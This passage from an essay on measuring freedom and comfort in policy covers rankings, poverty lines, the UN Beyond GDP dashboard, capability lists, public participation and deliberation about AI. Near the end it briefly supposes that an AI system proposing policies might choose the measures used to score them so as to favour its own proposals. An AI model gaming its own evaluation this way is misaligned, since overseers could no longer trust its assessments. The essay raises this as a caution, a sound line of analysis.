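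That may be too strong, since a minister might want a better rank only to avoid embarrassment. Nguyen draws a similar distinction for American law schools, which had to compete for places in a magazine's rankings, whatever they valued, or lose donors and applicants. There is better evidence that the rankings changed what students valued. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that applicants used to compare the schools' different missions and think about what they wanted from a legal career. After the rankings appeared, most seemed to assume that the highest-ranked school was the best one for them. Some were only responding to employers, who also read the rankings, but many seemed to care about rank for its own sake.

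### Settling a moral dispute unnoticed

Philosophers use the term "thick concepts" for concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as cruelty. Comfort, freedom and poverty are thick concepts too, because nobody can define them for a survey without some view of what is good or bad for people. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a claim that depends on such a definition a mixed claim. "Assigned rooms make residents more comfortable" is a mixed claim, though it looks purely factual, and someone who rejects its definition of comfort has no reason to accept it. Alexandrova thinks science can include such claims, but researchers risk imposing a disputed value on people or relying on one without noticing.

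Britain's child poverty figures show how a measure can narrow a value. The main measure counted children as poor if their household's income was below 60% of the median. In 2010/11 the number of children counted as poor fell by about 300,000, mainly because the median had fallen after the recession. Poor families had gained little. Whether poverty had fallen depends on whether it means being too far behind other people or lacking necessities. Specialists had argued about this for decades, but someone who read only the headline figure would not have known about the dispute.

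*Counting What Counts* (2026), from the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes measures of progress to complement gross domestic product (GDP). It fixes its poverty line at a baseline, so a recession would no longer appear to reduce poverty. But fixing the line is also a moral choice, because if most people grew richer for 20 years, a family could fall far behind them without ever counting as poor.

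### Does a measure favour the lives that fit it?

One argument against optimising freedom and comfort combines several of these worries:

1. What freedom and comfort mean to a person depends on that person's life.
2. An indicator that compares people must give each word a single meaning for everybody.
3. A government or machine that maximises the indicator will favour people whose lives fit that meaning.
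4. Therefore, maximising measured freedom and comfort favours some ways of living over others, even if nobody intends it.

Nguyen supports the first premise with the philosopher Elijah Millgram's view that people learn what to value by living with a goal and noticing how it goes. As a rock climber, Nguyen was miserable while trying to move up the standard difficulty scale, but began to flourish after looking for elegant climbs instead. Groups adapt their values too. The writer Jane Jacobs noticed that people in dense cities prize privacy because friendly conversation with every passer-by would overwhelm them.

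The premise is much weaker for severe deprivation. People disagree about whether 15 °C or 22 °C is more comfortable, but hardly anyone is comfortable sleeping in the snow. A tenant whose landlord locks them in has lost freedom, whatever they value. So the premise is a good reason to distrust fine distinctions among tolerable lives, but it doesn't undermine basic minimums.

Nguyen supports the second premise with the history of measurement. The English "hide" was the amount of land needed to support an average family, so a hide in a fertile valley was smaller than one on poor soil. A king who gave every soldier a hide gave them all roughly the same livelihood. Ten acres each would have left those on poor soil with less. But only local people could judge how large a hide should be. The historian Theodore Porter argues that central governments therefore came to prefer measures like the acre,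 which officials could use without local knowledge.

The hide also shows that the second premise is too strong. Its purpose was the same for everyone, but the amount of land varied with the circumstances. The care questionnaire ASCOT does something similar when it asks people whether they have as much control over daily life as they want. But outsiders can't easily check the answers, which may reflect adaptive preferences. It is hard for an institution to adapt an indicator to people's lives and also make it easy to verify from a distance.

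The third premise depends on how the government uses the indicator. Suppose 80 of the city's 100 assigned residents want a warmer bedroom, and 20 would rather have a place where they could keep a dog. A model that maximises warm nights will spend any extra money on heating, and none on making room for dogs, as long as one more warm night is possible. If the city instead requires 25 warm nights a month for everyone who wants them, spending more on heating doesn't improve the model's result once it has met that minimum. The residents who want a dog will still get nothing unless someone speaks up for them, but there may be money left to give them what they want.

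The argument therefore works against maximising one detailed scale but largely fails against setting floors. It also doesn't show that a city would treat different lives more equally without indicators. A caseworker with complete discretion may favour articulate applicants with familiar tastes, and the pattern would be hard to detect without figures.

### The case for measuring anyway

Defenders of measurement reply that goals with numbers attached take priority over goals without them. When the economist Mahbub ul Haq was planning the Human Development Index (HDI), Amartya Sen objected that a single number could not represent something as complex as human development. Haq answered that they needed a number as vulgar as gross national product but less blind to social conditions. Sen later admitted that Haq had been right, because the index attracted attention that tables of separate figures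 had not.

But measuring a goal does not guarantee that governments will prioritize it. The HDI is 36 years old, yet according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* (2026), governments still watch GDP most closely. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP admits that earlier alternatives had little political influence. It blames the appeal of a single familiar figure, GDP's place in laws and financial rules, the confusing variety of alternatives and weak political incentives.

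Policy can also protect some goals strongly without putting a number on them. The expert group says torture and forced disappearances cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics, and recommends institutional safeguards and qualitative monitoring as well as indicators. Like Rawls's basic liberties, a ban on torture can be a minimum requirement, so it does not have to be weighed against income in an objective function.

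Another reply is to accept that definitions of freedom and comfort are moral and ask researchers to defend them openly. Standard tests of construct validity can show that two comfort questionnaires agree, but both may rest on the same poor idea of comfort. Alexandrova would have researchers state the value judgements behind a definition, check whether they are controversial and discuss them with the people affected. This deals well with unnoticed moral choices, but it would have done little about the doctors' appointments, since the practices could have gamed an openly agreed target just as easily.

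### Showing indicators side by side

A dashboard shows several indicators without combining them, so a rise in loneliness remains visible even when incomes grow. The UN expert group's dashboard has 31: five for peace, human rights and respect for the planet, 14 for current well-being, and six each for equity and sustainability. Nearly half come from the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's existing targets. According to the United Nations (2026), participants at an event in October 2025 had wanted only 15 to 20.

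None of the 31 indicators measures freedom of choice or whether people have a say in how their country is governed. The expert group says that human rights include civic and political rights, but of its two human rights indicators, one covers discrimination or harassment and the other covers violence by partners. The group comes closest to measuring self-government when it asks whether people are satisfied with public services and have confidence in the civil service, and the benevolent planner's subjects could easily say yes to both. Many participants in the group's consultations had warned against politically sensitive indicators, which may help explain these gaps.

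A dashboard also doesn't show whether conditions have improved overall when some indicators rise and others fall. The expert group therefore also wanted a few headline figures, but could not agree on any. One option was to adjust household income for inequality. Another would also lower a country's score if it fell short of a benchmark in areas such as health or air quality. This second option requires estimates of how much income people would give up for better health or cleaner air. The group says that such estimates exist for life expectancy but not yet for some other dimensions. Including freedom would require estimating how much income people would give up for it.

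The United Nations reports that governments also disagree, with some wanting no headline number, some wanting a few and others wanting a single index. Talks led by Spain and Malaysia resumed in November and are meant to produce a General Assembly resolution.

The evidence that dashboards can last is stronger than the evidence that they improve decisions. The expert group finds that dashboards last when governments build them into routine work, as New Zealand and Ireland did with well-being budgets. To show that the indicators made a difference, researchers would need to find spending decisions that would have been different without them.

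### Fixed lists and open ones

Any dashboard needs a list of what to measure. Robeyns holds that every capability theory must choose its dimensions, but leaves open which ones. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposes ten central capabilities, including bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, play and control over one's environment. Nussbaum argues that governments should guarantee everyone a minimum level of each, so that plenty of one cannot make up for too little of another. The items are general, and each country can specify them in its own way.

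Sen is willing to use lists for particular purposes but refuses to endorse one fixed list that theorists have drawn up without public discussion. He also notes that priorities change. In his example, a list for India at independence in 1947 could reasonably have concentrated on things like basic education and health, but the internet has since made access to communication important too.

Nussbaum replies that "freedom" is too vague to guide policy until someone says which freedoms matter. Some freedoms, such as a factory owner's freedom to pollute, harm other people. Public discussion may also fail where women have learned to expect little, because nobody may think to mention what they lack. This is a serious objection to relying on discussion alone, but people who disagree with Nussbaum's list had no part in choosing it.

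Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission tried to combine the two approaches. Tania Burchardt and Polly Vizard drew up a first list from international human rights treaties, then revised it after workshops and interviews with members of the public, including people at high risk of discrimination. The revised list had ten areas, including "participation, influence and voice". Starting from treaties made it harder for political rights to be left out just because nobody in a workshop mentioned them. The commission used the framework in its official reviews of equality and later reduced the ten areas to six but kept participation, which suggests that a list can be revised without losing its politically awkward items.

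### Letting the public choose

The Minimum Income Standard shows that ordinary people can agree on a detailed definition of an adequate life. Alexandrova and the public policy researcher Mark Fabian took a similar approach to the broader concept of thriving. They worked with the British anti-poverty charity Turn2us and people who had experienced financial hardship to develop an account of it. An account like this should suit the charity's work better than a national index. But if every charity wrote its own definition, nobody could compare results across groups.

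Larger consultations reach more people but give each less influence. In 2010 and 2011, Britain's statistical office asked the public what mattered to them. It received about 34,000 responses, and its own staff then chose the indicators. The UN's 2026 consultation on measures beyond GDP drew more than 160 submissions, and a separate online meeting for organisations such as charities, universities and businesses had more than 200 participants. People in assigned rooms are unlikely to have been among them.

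Measures chosen by the public can still fail to fit some people's lives. If the city's 100 residents voted on a single indicator, the 80 who wanted warmth would outvote the 20 who wanted dogs. The groups that set the Minimum Income Standard reduce this danger by asking members for reasons, but a minority can't give its reasons if none of its members are in the group.

### Revising and contesting measures

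Measures go out of date as people's lives change. Britain now tracks 59 well-being indicators. According to the United Nations, the pandemic led to a stronger focus on inequality, including the gender pay gap and unpaid care. Revising measures makes it harder to compare figures over time, so the UN expert group wants countries to publish any changes in method with the results.

A government can also revise a measure because it dislikes the results. A 2010 law committed British governments to reducing child poverty and used the 60% line as one of its measures. In 2016, with the targets well out of reach, Parliament abolished them at the government's request. Ministers had also planned to end the legal duty to report the income figures, but the House of Lords made them keep it. An independent body with a fixed timetable would be a safer judge of when a measure needs to change.

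Individuals also need a way to challenge decisions based on a measure. In 2016 the US state of Arkansas began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received. It cut care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal aid lawyers sued the state and discovered that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. In 2018 a judge ordered the state to stop using the system. The challenge succeeded, but it took about two years and free legal help. The right to contest a decision does not help people who accept a wrong one or never learn how the system reached it.

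### Deliberating about an AI system

Deliberation can also happen before a government adopts an AI system. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) proposes a framework for judging a system by its effect on people's freedom, to complement existing risk assessments. The framework distinguishes freedom as capability, which covers conditions internal to a person, from freedom as opportunity, which covers the options and constraints around them. Participants start from the SDGs and discuss food, health, education and housing under capability, and work, inequality, the environment and just institutions under opportunity.

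| Stage | Who takes part | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Policymakers, with representatives of the other groups | Scope, list of participants, rules for reaching a decision |
| Discussing the effects | Policymakers, affected people, independent experts, developers and interpreters | Working definitions and a log of arguments |
| Deciding | The same people as in the first stage | A decision, with reasons and remaining disagreements |

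At the second stage, participants make judgements such as "clearly enables", "mixed" or "clearly constrains". If the city used AI to assign rooms, they might choose "clearly enables" for housing but "clearly constrains" for opportunity, because residents can't choose where to live. The first judgement would not cancel out the second. A machine could not maximise the result, because the framework produces arguments instead of a score.

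Fourie uses "capability" differently from Sen, for whom a capability depends on both the person and their surroundings. When a wheelchair user can't reach a flat up a staircase, the problem is the combination of person and building, and it is unclear where Fourie's participants should record it. Housing and clean water are also odd examples of internal conditions. Affected people have to respond to an open invitation, which favours those with time and confidence. Fourie expects the process to be slow but not prohibitively so.

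In participatory modelling, people who use or run a service help build the simulation. They describe how the service works and what they think is fair, modellers turn this into rules for simulated agents, and the participants then criticise the results. The Living Library describes an open-access book, edited by Petra Ahrweiler and Nigel Gilbert, that takes a participatory approach to AI in social services. Its case studies, from nine countries with different values, model how AI might support or replace existing ways of allocating welfare.

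Participation is a promising way to discover that a model has left something out, since a homeless person may know about an obstacle that no dataset records. But the modellers still decide how to express that obstacle as a rule. To find out whether participation improves services, researchers would have to compare claimants' lives under systems designed with and without it, because participants' approval of a model would not be enough evidence.

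### Is choosing the measures part of self-government?

The range the city chose for counting dwellings determined whether the grant or the room came out ahead. If self-government includes the power to make and change rules, it must include some power over choices like that. Nguyen (2024) makes a similar claim about individuals, that continuing to deliberate over exactly how we articulate our values is a core process of autonomy and self-governance.

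People can govern themselves without choosing every measure personally. A city council can leave the calibration of thermometers to engineers, just as in the UN talks governments give political direction and statistical offices do the technical work. But moral choices often look technical, and few councillors would ask to debate whether a scale should stop at 20 dwellings or 100. Analysts could show the council every such choice that changes which policy ranks first, and leave the rest to specialists.

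Automation raises the question of whether it matters how measures are chosen, or only how well they fit. Nguyen is undecided about whether giving up control over one's values is bad in itself, and mainly argues that standard measures fit people badly. A capable AI system might remove that objection by interviewing every resident, writing a separate definition of comfort for each and updating it as their lives changed. If fit were all that mattered, this could be better than anything a committee would produce. But if people should also work out for themselves what they value, and settle with their neighbours what they owe one another, even a perfect set of measures from a machine would deprive them of the chance to do so.

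Even someone who cares only about results has reason to be careful about letting an AI system choose the measures, because the system needs a standard for what makes a measure good, and somebody has to supply it. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP makes the related point that statistical methods that derive an index's weights from patterns in the data leave the underlying value judgements implicit. A system that also proposes policies should not choose how the city scores them, because it could pick measures that favour its own proposals.

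UNDP's *A matter of choice* (2025) argues that people's decisions about the design and use of AI will determine how it affects their lives more than its abilities will. The city could follow this advice and still use AI to look for missing indicators and test how much each one matters. Residents or their representatives would then decide which to adopt, for a limited term and with a right of appeal. Suppose the system recommended dropping the count of available dwellings because it hardly helped to predict residents' satisfaction. If residents had stopped hoping for a flat after years of refusals, the prediction could be accurate and the recommendation still wrong, because they might want the city to keep counting dwellings when they had so few to choose from.
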